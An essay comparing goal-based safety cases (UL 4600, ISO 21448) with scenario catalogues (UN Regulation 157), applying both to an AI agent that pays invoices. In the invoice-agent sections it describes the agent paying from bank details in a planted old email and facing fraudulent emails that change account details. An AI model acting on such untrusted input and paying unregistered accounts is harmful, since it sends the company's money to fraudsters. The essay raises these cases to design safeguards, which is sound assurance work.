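# UL 4600-style safety cases and scenario catalogues as ways to assure AI agents

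## Safety cases, scenario catalogues and open-ended agents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A scenario catalogue is a set of test situations with pass criteria. Both help people decide whether a machine may go into service, and makers and regulators of self-driving cars use them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case.

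Companies now face the same decision about AI agents, programs that use a language model to read messages, look things up and take actions. Some of these actions, such as bank transfers, are hard to reverse. A company that wants to give an agent access to its money needs a reason to think this is safe enough, and it isn't obvious what would count as a good reason.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

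Safety cases are an old tool. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, cars, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that use them now. The usual definition comes from a British defence standard. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that UL 4600 takes it over almost word for word, and that whoever writes the case must also define what "safe" means in it. (Koopman worked on UL 4600 himself.)

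A case has three ingredients. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out true or false. Evidence is a record of something that somebody tested, measured, inspected or observed. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a theatre hangs a heavy lamp above its stage:

- **Top claim:** the lamp will not fall on anyone during a performance.
- **Supporting claims:** the clamp holds the lamp; if the clamp fails, a steel cable catches it.
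- **Evidence:** a test record in which the clamp held ten times the lamp's weight; a drop test of the cable, and an inspector's dated note that a technician had attached it.

The argument that joins these levels is that the lamp can fall only if the clamp and cable both fail, and that they are very unlikely to fail together. The top claim could be false even if all the evidence in the list is genuine. If the clamp and cable hang from the same rotten beam, both could fail at once, and no test of either part would reveal the problem. A reviewer has a chance of finding this flaw in the argument only if somebody has written the argument down. Engineers often draw it as a diagram, most commonly in a format called Goal Structuring Notation.

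*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) separates direct evidence, which bears on the claim itself, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence can be trusted. The clamp's test record is direct evidence, and a certificate that the test rig measures weight correctly is backing for it. The paper also calls for a second, independent argument where an accident would be severe, partly because any single source of evidence can prove insufficient. Testing soon becomes insufficient when the claim is that failures are extremely rare.

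The safety case also has to be updated as the system changes. Feakins and colleagues insist that it run from the start of development until the system goes out of use. If the theatre buys a heavier lamp or moves the show outdoors where it is windy, the old case no longer covers the lamp above the stage.

### Goals and prescriptions

A theatre inspector could write a prescriptive rule for hanging a stage lamp, such as "Use a 10 mm bolt", which fixes the means. The inspector could instead write a goal-based rule, such as "Show that the load is safely held". A goal-based standard likewise states what the developer must show and lets the developer choose how to show it. The developer usually responds with a safety case.

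Anyone with a calliper can check the bolt rule, and two inspectors will reach the same answer. But Penny and colleagues, who worked for the British aviation regulator and for a consultancy that makes safety-case software, describe several problems with prescriptive rules like this one. A firm that has fitted the prescribed bolt has met its legal duty, so if the lamp falls anyway, the fault appears to lie with the rule and the people who wrote it. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they fit new designs poorly, and they can stop firms from adopting better practice.

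Goal-based standards also have drawbacks. Some contractors working under goal-based British defence standards found it hard to formulate reasonable arguments or produce convincing evidence. People with the right expertise were scarce, and firms often called them in to justify a design that was already finished. Inspectors also need more skill to judge an argument than to measure a bolt. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* finds that purely goal-based or purely rules-based regulation is rare, and that goals often come with non-binding guidelines, while rules often have exceptions.

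UL 4600 is much more goal-based than prescriptive. Underwriters Laboratories, the organisation behind it, states that it defines no pass/fail criteria for safety. A scenario catalogue is harder to classify because it leaves developers entirely free in how they design the system but prescribes the test and the pass mark. One could call it prescriptive about evidence rather than design.

### Scenarios and operating conditions

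In vehicle engineering, a scenario describes an initial scene and the actions and events that change it over time. For example, a car is driving at 50 km/h in the right-hand lane when a van cuts in ahead of it and brakes. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a scenario becomes a test case when it has criteria for passing and failing, such as "the car does not touch the van". The paper also distinguishes scenarios by level of detail. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a van cuts in". A logical scenario turns that description into a space of parameters, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, and only concrete scenarios can be run. One line in a catalogue may therefore stand for a very large number of possible tests, of which the assessor runs a sample.

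Testers use scenarios largely for practical reasons. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021) explain in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* that the older method, driving a prototype a very long distance and counting what goes wrong, would take too much time and money for an automated vehicle. Scenarios let testers test the interesting situations directly.

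A safety case or scenario catalogue applies only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the developer intends the system to operate, such as certain roads in daylight and without snow. With older machines, the human in charge was mostly responsible for staying within such limits. A pilot, for example, is supposed to know which weather to avoid. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous system has no such person to rely on, so its safety has to include keeping it inside its domain. It should decline a trip that would lead outside, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an abrupt change in conditions puts it outside.

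### The situations nobody listed

Even inside the domain, a system can do harm when nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The draft text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification has a gap, and adds that such gaps may be known or unknown at any given time.

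The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A gentle stop behind a braking lorry on a dry road is known and safe. Low sun that blinds a camera is known and unsafe. The developer can add another sensor or rule out driving at such moments, and then test the remedy. Many situations that the developer has not identified are harmless. Others are hazardous, and the word "unknown", used alone, will mean only these.

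It is hard to give an example of something still unknown, but there are past examples. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its back half and drove into it. Presumably nobody had a test for that situation before the crash, but anyone could write one once it was known.

A developer cannot write a test for a situation it has not thought of, nor can it count such situations. Even a count would not show how much risk they pose. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that the risk from a group of scenarios depends on how often they occur and how bad the harm is, as well as on how many there are. A thousand unknown situations that each occur once a century may therefore matter less than one that occurs every week.

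*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of this group as the original part of the SOTIF approach. As Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise the standard, developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistics-based testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Such testing can cover unknown scenarios because, if cars drive through a representative sample of real traffic for long enough and nothing bad happens, bad events cannot be very frequent, even those nobody named in advance. This argument depends on the sample being representative and the driving being long enough, and the standard gives less help with these conditions than one might wish. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard offers sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the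 size of the hazardous set.

Koopman and Widen instead criticise the standard for presuming that developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. The standard does provide for correction afterwards. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the developer must define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, including checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

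### An agent that pays invoices

These methods come from vehicles, and a single example can show how they apply to software. A company receives its suppliers' invoices by email and wants a program to pay them. The program can read the invoice mailbox, look up suppliers in the company's register, and issue payments from the company's bank account. It could pay a fraudster, pay the same bill twice, or pay the wrong amount. None of these errors physically injures anyone, so they cause no harm under the narrowest automotive definition, which counts only physical injury. UL 4600 uses a broader notion of loss that includes property damage, and a safety case for this program would have to count lost money as well.

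The company could build the program as a fixed workflow or an open-ended agent. In a fixed workflow, designers set the steps and branches in code beforehand, though a model may carry out some of the steps. In an open-ended agent, a language model chooses the next step and which tools to use, within its permissions. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* draws this distinction between workflows and agents.

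In the fixed-workflow version, a model reads each email and fills in four fields: supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account. Ordinary code then checks, in order, whether the supplier is in the register, whether the bank account matches the one on file, whether the invoice number is new, and whether the amount is under 5,000 euros. As soon as one check fails, the code sends the invoice to a clerk. If all four pass, it pays the invoice.

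That makes five paths, four to the clerk and one to a payment, and a tester could try them all in a morning. Even if every check ran every time, four yes-or-no answers would give only sixteen combinations. This doesn't make the workflow safe, because the emails can vary without limit and the model may misread one. If it enters 1,900 euros for a 190-euro invoice, the right supplier gets the wrong sum. But unless the code or the register is faulty, no email can cause a payment to an account that is not on file, however the model reads it.

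In the open-ended version, the model has three tools (read mail, search the register, issue a payment) and an instruction to pay what the company owes and to ask a clerk when in doubt. It calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. With three tools, a run of ten calls has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible sequences, and a run of twenty has about 3.5 billion. The true number of possible runs is far higher, because calls also differ in the email read, the words searched, and the amount and account paid. The model may also handle the same invoice differently each time, since its output commonly varies from run to run.

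When an invoice comes from a supplier that is not in the register, the workflow hands it to the clerk. The agent might instead search the mailbox, find a two-year-old message from what looks like the same firm under an earlier name, and pay using the bank details in it. A sensible clerk might have done the same, but the money could also go to whoever planted the message. Nobody at the company wrote that branch, so a tester working from the design would not have found it.

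One response is to avoid the open-ended agent, which may be right for many companies. Anthropic, which sells the models that such agents run on, recommends the simplest solution that works and warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors. It reserves them for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path. An agent appeals to this company because it might handle the odd invoices that the workflow leaves for the clerk. As a compromise, the company could use the agent but restrict its payment tool to accounts in the register. It could then state and check that limit, even though it cannot list the routes by which the agent might reach it.

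The vocabulary of vehicle safety applies fairly easily to AI agents. The agent's operational design domain might be invoices in euros, from registered suppliers, arriving at one mailbox. Its unknowns are the combinations of email, register entry and chosen step that lead to a bad payment and that nobody at the company has thought of. It is much less clear whether the methods of vehicle safety apply as well.

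Suppose the developers run the open-ended agent on 500 test invoices, including duplicates and some with forged bank details or changed company names, and it handles every one correctly. That may satisfy the finance director, but the auditor may ask why those results should hold for next month's invoices, and what would stop a bad payment if the model made a mistake. For driverless cars, The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules adopted in June 2026 require credible testing, evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring. A company with an invoice agent has no such rules to follow, so it has to decide for itself whether passing the tests is enough, whether a sound safety argument is enough, or whether it needs both.

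## What UL 4600 requires

The company with the invoice agent has no rules to follow, but it can look at those that developers of driverless cars use. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must contain. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that it is a voluntary industry standard.

### Origin and editions

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. A month later Mike Wagner, chief executive of the engineering firm Edge Case Research, gave a talk at an Underwriters Laboratories (UL) event. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, then began talking to him about a standard for such vehicles.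 Koopman, Edge Case's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the standard's lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts, including developers, academics, an insurer and the US Department of Transportation, approved the text after receiving hundreds of comments.

UL published the 281-page first edition on 1 April 2020. The draft the panel voted on, dated 13 December 2019, is free to read, and according to UL (2019), the vast majority of its content is identical to that of the first edition.

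The second edition, published in March 2022, revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, assessment and sensors. The third, published in March 2023, added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's web shop lists that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. In his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, Koopman predicted a new edition every year or two, so the pace has slowed. The clause numbers below come from writers who used different versions, and some may have changed.

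The truck developer Gatik, which makes deliveries for Walmart and Pepsi, builds its safety case framework on UL 4600, according to UL Standards & Engagement. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines the standard with a newer ISO document on automated driving.

### What the case has to cover

Clause 1.1 limits the standard to vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode, and clause 1.2 assumes that no human supervises the driving. Clause 1.3 explains that the text says "item" instead of "vehicle" because a car's safety may depend on services and support processes outside the car, which the safety case has to include. For example, a cloud planning system that chooses the car's route is part of the item.

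UL (2023) gives examples of very untidy conditions. In one, a car is the first to arrive in a farm field used for overflow parking, with cows and hay bales scattered about and nobody to direct it. In another, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, and injured people are calling for autonomous taxis to take them to hospital. A developer may exclude such scenes from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion itself creates no unacceptable risk.

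UL uses snow as an example. Even if a developer excludes snow from the domain, the safety case must still cover it, because unforecast snow may start during a trip. The developer argues that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. Because another car may hit it there, the developer also argues, with evidence, that snow is so rare in that location that the added risk from occasional stops is acceptable. This last argument fails if the company later moves the same cars, unchanged, to a snowier city.

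The standard also covers much that happens away from the road. The developer has to consider whether the training data are biased or incomplete, whether the simulator is realistic enough, and whether an engineering tool has a defect. The safety case must also cover maintenance, updates and the vehicle's retirement.

### Prompts, grades and pitfalls

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of relevant "prompt elements". Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that these are a comprehensive list of "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to the difficulty of detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

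The four grades of prompt differ in how far the developer may depart from them. Every safety case must address the mandatory prompts. A developer may skip a required prompt only if it can't apply to the vehicle, such as a prompt about lidar for a car without lidar. A developer may leave out a highly recommended prompt but must give a reason. Recommended prompts are optional.

UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole item (prompt 6.1.1.3.a), so a developer who doesn't do this has to explain why. Koopman and Widen contrast this with the usual practice in the car industry, which is to treat the system as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Suppose the invoice company has identified 200 ways in which its agent might make a bad payment, each with an expected cost of 50 euros a year. Nobody would delay a release over any one of them, but their total expected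 cost is 10,000 euros a year.

The length of the lists has put some developers off. Koopman replies that developers have to deal only with what matters for their vehicle, and that the lists are meant to keep them from missing something that does. The developer makes the first judgement about what matters and records the reasons, which an assessor can then challenge.

Along with the prompts, the standard lists pitfalls, including bad arguments that developers are prone to make. A typical one would be that a car must be safe because it has driven a million kilometres without killing anyone. A car that averaged one fatal crash every ten million kilometres would still have about a 90% chance of that record, so the record is very weak evidence that the car's rate is lower. An engineer who knows this may still make the mistake under pressure to release, and a written warning makes it easier for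 a colleague to object.

Clause 1.6 of UL 4600 describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and the prompt lists as non-exhaustive. UL expects design teams to add topics that suit their own vehicle and its operational design domain.

### How goal-based is it?

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), a paper from the robotaxi company, describes UL 4600 in the usual way. It calls the standard's approach "goal-based and technology-agnostic" and explicitly non-prescriptive about the overall design process. This is fair but incomplete. A developer can choose any sensors, computers and software, and the standard does not set an acceptable level of risk.

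A standard with nearly 300 pages of topics is still an odd example of leaving people free to choose. UL itself describes a claim-based approach that "prescribes topics" for the safety case. Some of the requirements are also quite specific:

- The developer must keep a hazard log, which *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes as a list of the identified hazards and their mitigation status. Feakins and colleagues add that an organisation may link such a log to a tracking system that assigns the work of reducing each unacceptable risk.
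- A claim that the car perceives its surroundings well enough must rest on at least two measurements, under section 8.4.1 of the voting draft. These are the rate at which the car misses real objects and the rate at which it detects objects that aren't there.
- The safety case must include safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the case.

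Even these mostly prescribe records and measurements. For example, the draft requires a developer to report how often the car misses an object, but leaves the developer to argue what rate is low enough. An addition in the second edition is closer to an ordinary product rule because it governs what people can do with the vehicle. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), clause 7.3.1.2 now requires that an authorised operator or occupant be allowed to get out safely on demand, unconditionally.

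The label therefore fits the vehicle better than the safety case. Developers have wide freedom in how they design the vehicle, but far less in which questions they answer and which records they keep. Koopman acknowledges this: "What you don't have flexibility in is in how you describe that it's safe." I think this trade-off is reasonable, because a long list of questions gives a starting point to firms like the British defence contractors who struggled to formulate an argument.

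### Topics to argue and situations to pass

A prompt about black tyre treads on a black road resembles an entry in a scenario catalogue, but it requires the developer to explain why the risk is acceptable, rather than to run the system and compare the result with a pass mark. The explanation can rely on a design feature, a statistical estimate, a test result or a limit on where the vehicle goes.

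Invoice fraud often involves changed bank details. A catalogue might test for this with an invoice that comes from a registered supplier's usual address but gives a new account number. The agent passes if it pays nothing and asks the clerk. An agent that passes might still fail when the same request arrives as a forwarded conversation or in Portuguese. Even if the tester added those versions, a fraudster could think of one that isn't in the catalogue.

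A list of topics might instead contain the entry "false or outdated payment details". The company could answer that its payment tool rejects any account not in the register. It would support this by inspecting the tool's code, trying to pay unregistered accounts, and showing who has permission to edit the register. This argument covers emails that nobody has imagined, because the tool rejects unregistered accounts whatever the email says. But a good reviewer should notice that a fraudster could persuade the clerk to put a false account into the register.

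The topic therefore covers more than the test, but it is harder to assess. Reviewers may well disagree about whether the company has said enough about its clerk, whereas two people who run the same test on the same recorded output will agree on the result. The reviewers are also judging an argument that the company wrote, and a developer can more easily cover a lack of evidence with confident prose than explain away a failed test.

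A list of topics can also be incomplete. If nobody thought to include payment details, the list would be no better than a catalogue without a test for them. But a topic can be more general than a test. A list can sensibly include "What happens when the agent meets something its developers did not expect?" To test this, somebody has to choose a particular event and add it to the catalogue, and that event is then no longer unexpected.

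UL 4600 is compatible with scenario testing. Its scope includes testing and simulation, and it allows a developer to take credit for conforming to ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, which uses scenarios. Test results can serve as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case, but a developer cannot complete the case just by passing a fixed list of tests. The standard sets no pass mark, states that its own lists are incomplete, and requires the developer to keep looking for gaps after release.

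### What it demands on unknowns

*Risk Management Core* quotes clause 6.3.1 of the standard: "Potentially relevant hazards shall be identified." Nobody can identify every such hazard, so the standard relies mostly on continuing to collect evidence once the vehicle is in use.

Koopman and Widen think this is necessary because hazards on the road may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many kinds of rare event together make up a substantial share of the risk. If there were 10,000 kinds of hazard, and a car met each kind once in ten million kilometres on average, it would meet a hazard about every thousand kilometres. If the developer found and fixed a hundred kinds before release, the car would still meet hazards almost as often as before. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how heavy the tail of real traffic is. But if real traffic is anything like this, a developer could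 work very hard on its list of scenarios and remove only a small part of the danger.

Koopman and Widen read UL 4600 as less demanding than ISO 21448 before release and more demanding afterwards. A developer may release a system if it expects the risk to be acceptable, even while admitting that this expectation is quite uncertain, but it must then use field data to find the hazards it missed.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists the clauses that make this a requirement. Clause 16.1.1 requires the safety case to include the indicators, and clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 cover how to define them. Clause 16.3.1 covers collecting data, including threshold violations, and clause 16.3.2 covers using those data to improve the vehicle. Prompt 5.4.3.2 requires indicators where evidence concerns aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce. Clause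 14.6.2 also requires the developer to mitigate the risks of software updates, and an update may call for new indicators (prompt 14.6.2.2).

Besides counting accidents, the indicators check whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether the field data match what the developer expected (Edge Case Research, 2020). For the invoice agent, an assumption might be that nearly all invoices come from registered suppliers. If a third of them suddenly came from unregistered suppliers, the company would have reason to reopen its safety case before any money went missing.

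An obvious objection is that this lets a company learn about dangers by exposing the public to them. A developer that releases a car with many rare, unknown hazards will discover some of them when the car hits something. UL 4600 limits this only indirectly. The developer has to argue before release that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard doesn't fix how uncertain that argument may be. Koopman and Widen would presumably reply that unknown hazards will remain in any case, and that a standard should make developers plan for them rather than let them assume the hazards are gone. I find this convincing as a reason to require monitoring, but much weaker as a reason to release early.

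### Who checks the case

The developer's own team assesses the safety case first. Koopman describes this self-assessment as the substantive technical one, since it draws on the expertise of the people who built the vehicle. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, roughly meaning that the assessor can follow each claim to its evidence. The independent assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to use an outside firm.

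The assessor approves the safety case, and the vehicle gets no special certification. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) quotes clause 1.2.3, under which the standard offers criteria "to determine the acceptability of a safety case". The assessor reports how far the developer has met the requirements, and nobody has to publish the report or the safety case. Koopman says that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

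Because of this secrecy, a passenger can't tell a careful safety case from a poor one, or even find out whether a case exists, unless the company chooses to say so. Some companies do, including Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas. Aurora had Edge Case review its safety case against UL 4600 and other guidance. The three-month review examined the structure of the case and a representative sample of the evidence. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the reviewers found the case well structured and actively maintained.

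Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora says he had no part in choosing the project or influencing its findings. Edge Case also helped to develop UL 4600, and Aurora had a member on the panel that approved it. These ties don't show that the review was lenient, and people who can judge a safety case tend to know each other because the field is small. Still, an outside assessor is not always much more independent than an employee in another department would be.

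### What carries over to a software agent

UL describes the standard as covering "fully autonomous systems that move", with examples including mining machines, farm equipment and small drones. A program that pays invoices doesn't move, so the company couldn't claim to conform to UL 4600. But it could borrow the method, and several of the standard's assumptions suit its agent well.

The most obvious parallel is the lack of supervision. If the agent issues payments that nobody approves one by one, it resembles a car with no driver, and the safety case can't rely on a person to catch each mistake. The standard's concern with learned components also applies, because the agent's decisions come from a model whose training data may be incomplete or biased. The company probably bought access to the model and has never seen that data, which puts it in a worse position than many car developers.

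The agent may also behave differently if the supplier replaces the model, even if the company has not changed its own code. Under UL 4600's broad notion of an item, the company would have to treat the supplier's model, the mail server and the supplier register as parts of what it is assessing, and review its argument when any of them changed.

UL 4600 fits AI agents much less well where people are involved. The standard excludes any credit for a human driver or supervisor, and it doesn't cover whether that person can do the job effectively. UL gives the example of a car that hands control to a driver after a ten-second warning. The standard covers whether the car gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is long enough. The invoice agent asks a clerk when in doubt. By analogy, the standard would help the company argue that the agent asks when it should, but would hardly help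 it argue that the clerk will notice a forged invoice. Many companies will want to rely on this kind of human approval.

Security is another large gap. UL 4600 requires a general security plan and includes some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles, but clause 1.5 puts the other details outside the standard. Most things a car meets on the road are not trying to deceive it, but the invoice agent reads messages from anyone who knows its address, and some senders want to steal money. Fraud should therefore be central to the agent's safety case.

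A developer can map the roads and keep the car to certain streets, even though Koopman and Widen call the road an open world. Limiting the content of the emails an agent handles is harder. Clause 1.4 also assumes that a vehicle goes between well-defined initial and end states, as on a trip between two addresses. A task such as "Pay what the company owes" has no natural end, although the company could create one by starting a fresh run for each invoice.

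Stopping usually does less harm when the invoice agent does it than when a robotaxi does. A robotaxi that stops because it can't handle a situation may block a fire engine, and Koopman and Widen count 74 cases in which the San Francisco fire department reported robotaxis interfering with its work. If the invoice agent stops before it issues a payment, the usual result is a late payment and an annoyed supplier, so the company can make it stop often.

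The company can't borrow the list of prompts. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) says many of the prompts are expected to apply to other kinds of autonomous system, but it does not try to supply extensive lists for those systems. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no established standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements, as developers in older industries can. The company would have to write its own "Did you think of that?" list, and its staff would tend to leave out whatever they had overlooked when they built the agent.

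## How scenario catalogues are used to approve automated vehicles

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in Europe or Japan, an authority has to confirm that the model meets technical rules. Much of this process, called type approval, relies on tests with fixed pass marks. A brake test, for instance, sets a speed and a maximum stopping distance. Scenario catalogues extend this approach to cars that drive themselves. The authority puts the car into a traffic situation, takes a measurement, and compares it with a limit.

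### From a sentence to a test run

Engineers turn the sentence "a van cuts in" into a logical scenario by choosing the quantities that determine how dangerous the manoeuvre is and giving each one a range. The van might be 0 to 40 km/h slower than the car, with a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a sideways drift of 0.5 to 2 metres per second. One concrete scenario within these ranges has the car at 60 km/h, the van at 40 km/h, a gap of 12 metres and a sideways drift of 1 metre per second.

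Dividing the ranges into steps of 1 km/h, 1 metre and 0.1 metres per second gives 41 × 46 × 16 = 30,176 concrete scenarios. This count covers only one speed of the car and excludes rain, bends and a lorry in the next lane. A simulator can run all of these scenarios, but a crew on a test track can't, so somebody has to choose which ones to run there.

If recordings of traffic show how often each gap and speed occurs, a tester can draw scenarios in those proportions and estimate how often the car would fail in ordinary driving. Most of these runs will be uneventful, so a tester who concentrates on small gaps and large speed differences will find more failures. To estimate the failure rate on the road, the tester then has to correct for how rare those conditions are.

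It can also be hard to know which scenarios to test. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, point out that an obstacle in one place may cause a hazard only if other obstacles are in particular places too, and that random sampling doesn't target such cases. They use one language model to write scenarios for a simulator and a second to criticise them. Depending on the simulation results, the framework then either stays close to a promising case or tries something new. They report that it finds more edge cases than the baseline methods they compared it with.

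### Where the scenarios come from

Experts can write much of a catalogue at their desks by listing combinations of conditions. For example, they might distinguish three kinds of road (the main carriageway, a slip road joining it and one leaving it), two things the car may be doing (keeping its lane or changing it), and four things a nearby vehicle may do (cut in, cut out, speed up or brake). That gives 24 combinations, and listing them all makes it unlikely that one will be forgotten. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, is similarly systematic. It groups scenarios by whether the disturbance comes from other traffic, from something that impairs the car's perception, or from something that upsets its control, such as a side wind. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would cite the standard as a basis for assessing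 scenario coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible scenarios the tests include.

Crash records add combinations that experts might have missed, with proof that they can happen. But they mostly record the mistakes of human drivers. Automated cars don't drive drunk, but they can make mistakes that few human drivers would, such as tracking the front half of an articulated bus and ignoring the back half.

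PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and focused on motorway driving, developed a method for building a scenario database from recorded traffic. Software searches the recordings for manoeuvres such as cut-ins, measures the gaps and speeds, and files them under the matching logical scenario. As the database grows, it shows how often different values occur. It will contain few of the most dangerous values, because people seldom drive that dangerously in front of a measuring vehicle. Safety Pool, a scenario database that the University of Warwick helped to set up, combines scenarios from several kinds of source so that companies and authorities can share them.

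### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

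The regulation's original text, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, requires the car to stay at least 1.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead at 20 km/h and 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) behind at 60 km/h. Another vehicle can cut in and reduce this gap below the minimum through no fault of the car, so the regulation has a separate rule for cut-ins.

The rule applies to a vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed lower than the car's. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the decisive moment, which comes when the outside of its front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. At that moment the tester takes the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car must avoid a crash if

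TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The first term comes from simple mechanics. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to shed a closing speed of v, and dividing this distance by v turns it into a time. The extra 0.35 seconds presumably allows for the system to react and the brakes to bite.

With the car at 60 km/h and the van at 40, the closing speed is 5.6 metres per second, and the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. The car has to avoid the van if the gap is 5 metres, but a collision after a 4-metre gap doesn't break this rule, though the car must still reduce the danger as far as it can. At 130 and 90 km/h, the closing speed doubles and the threshold gap roughly triples, to about 14 metres.

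An annex on track testing specifies test runs for the rule. The technical service, a testing body that works for the approval authority, varies the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed. It uses motorcycles as well as cars, and includes cut-ins that no system could avoid. It chooses the exact values, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the car to the test, and records them so that others can repeat the run.

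### A careful driver in four numbers

No rule of this kind covers every situation. Where the regulation sets no figure, the car must reduce the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The obvious difficulty is that people disagree about what such a driver would manage. The regulation therefore has an annex of guidance on what it calls traffic disturbance critical scenarios, with a model driver for three events: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead cuts out and reveals an obstacle, or a vehicle ahead brakes hard. For the cut-in, the model driver behaves as follows:

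| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices the van | when its centre is 0.375 m from the middle of its lane |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 s |
| Starts to brake | after another 0.75 s |
| Reaches full braking | after another 0.6 s, at 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) |

In the example with the car at 60 km/h and the van at 40, the car gets 6.4 metres closer to the van before the model driver brakes, another 2.9 metres closer while the braking builds up, and 0.7 metres closer after that. The driver therefore avoids the van if the gap was more than about 10 metres at the moment of noticing.

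The model driver notices the van before its tyre crosses the lane marking, so this distance is not directly comparable with the 4.5 metres in the fixed rule. If the tyre crosses 0.72 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 4 metres in that time, and the model driver needs about 6 metres at the marking. The fixed rule is therefore somewhat stricter than the model in this example.

The model lets an authority separate crashes that a system should have prevented from those it could not be expected to. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation now offers two models for this purpose. A manufacturer whose car hits the van at a gap of 3 metres can show that the model driver would have hit it too.

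Matching the model driver may be too easy a standard for a computer, which doesn't need more than a second to start braking. The model in the table also doesn't anticipate the van's move, whereas a real careful driver might have seen it catching up with a lorry and eased off before the van started to move over.

The invoice company would find this part hardest to copy. It could write a test in which an email changes a supplier's bank details, but somebody would have to decide what a competent and careful clerk would notice in the email, because that can't be calculated from physical quantities such as braking distance.

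### What an authority gains from a fixed test

Regulation No. 157 falls under a 1958 treaty whose member countries recognise each other's approvals, so a German authority may have to accept a car that a Japanese authority has approved. This is much easier if both use the same test and pass mark, and if the German authority can repeat the test when in doubt. If the approval rested on a long written argument, the German authority would also have to trust the Japanese authority's skill and patience in judging it.

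Being good at arguing also helps a developer less in a test than in a safety case. An authority can compare two manufacturers whose vehicles go through the same test runs, but comparing them is almost impossible when their safety cases divide up the problem differently.

Staged tests ensure that a car encounters the situation being tested. Draft EU rules expected automated cars to anticipate the behaviour of others. In its feedback, the European Transport Safety Council objected that a car might never need to do this during a public-road test, and called for track tests designed for the purpose.

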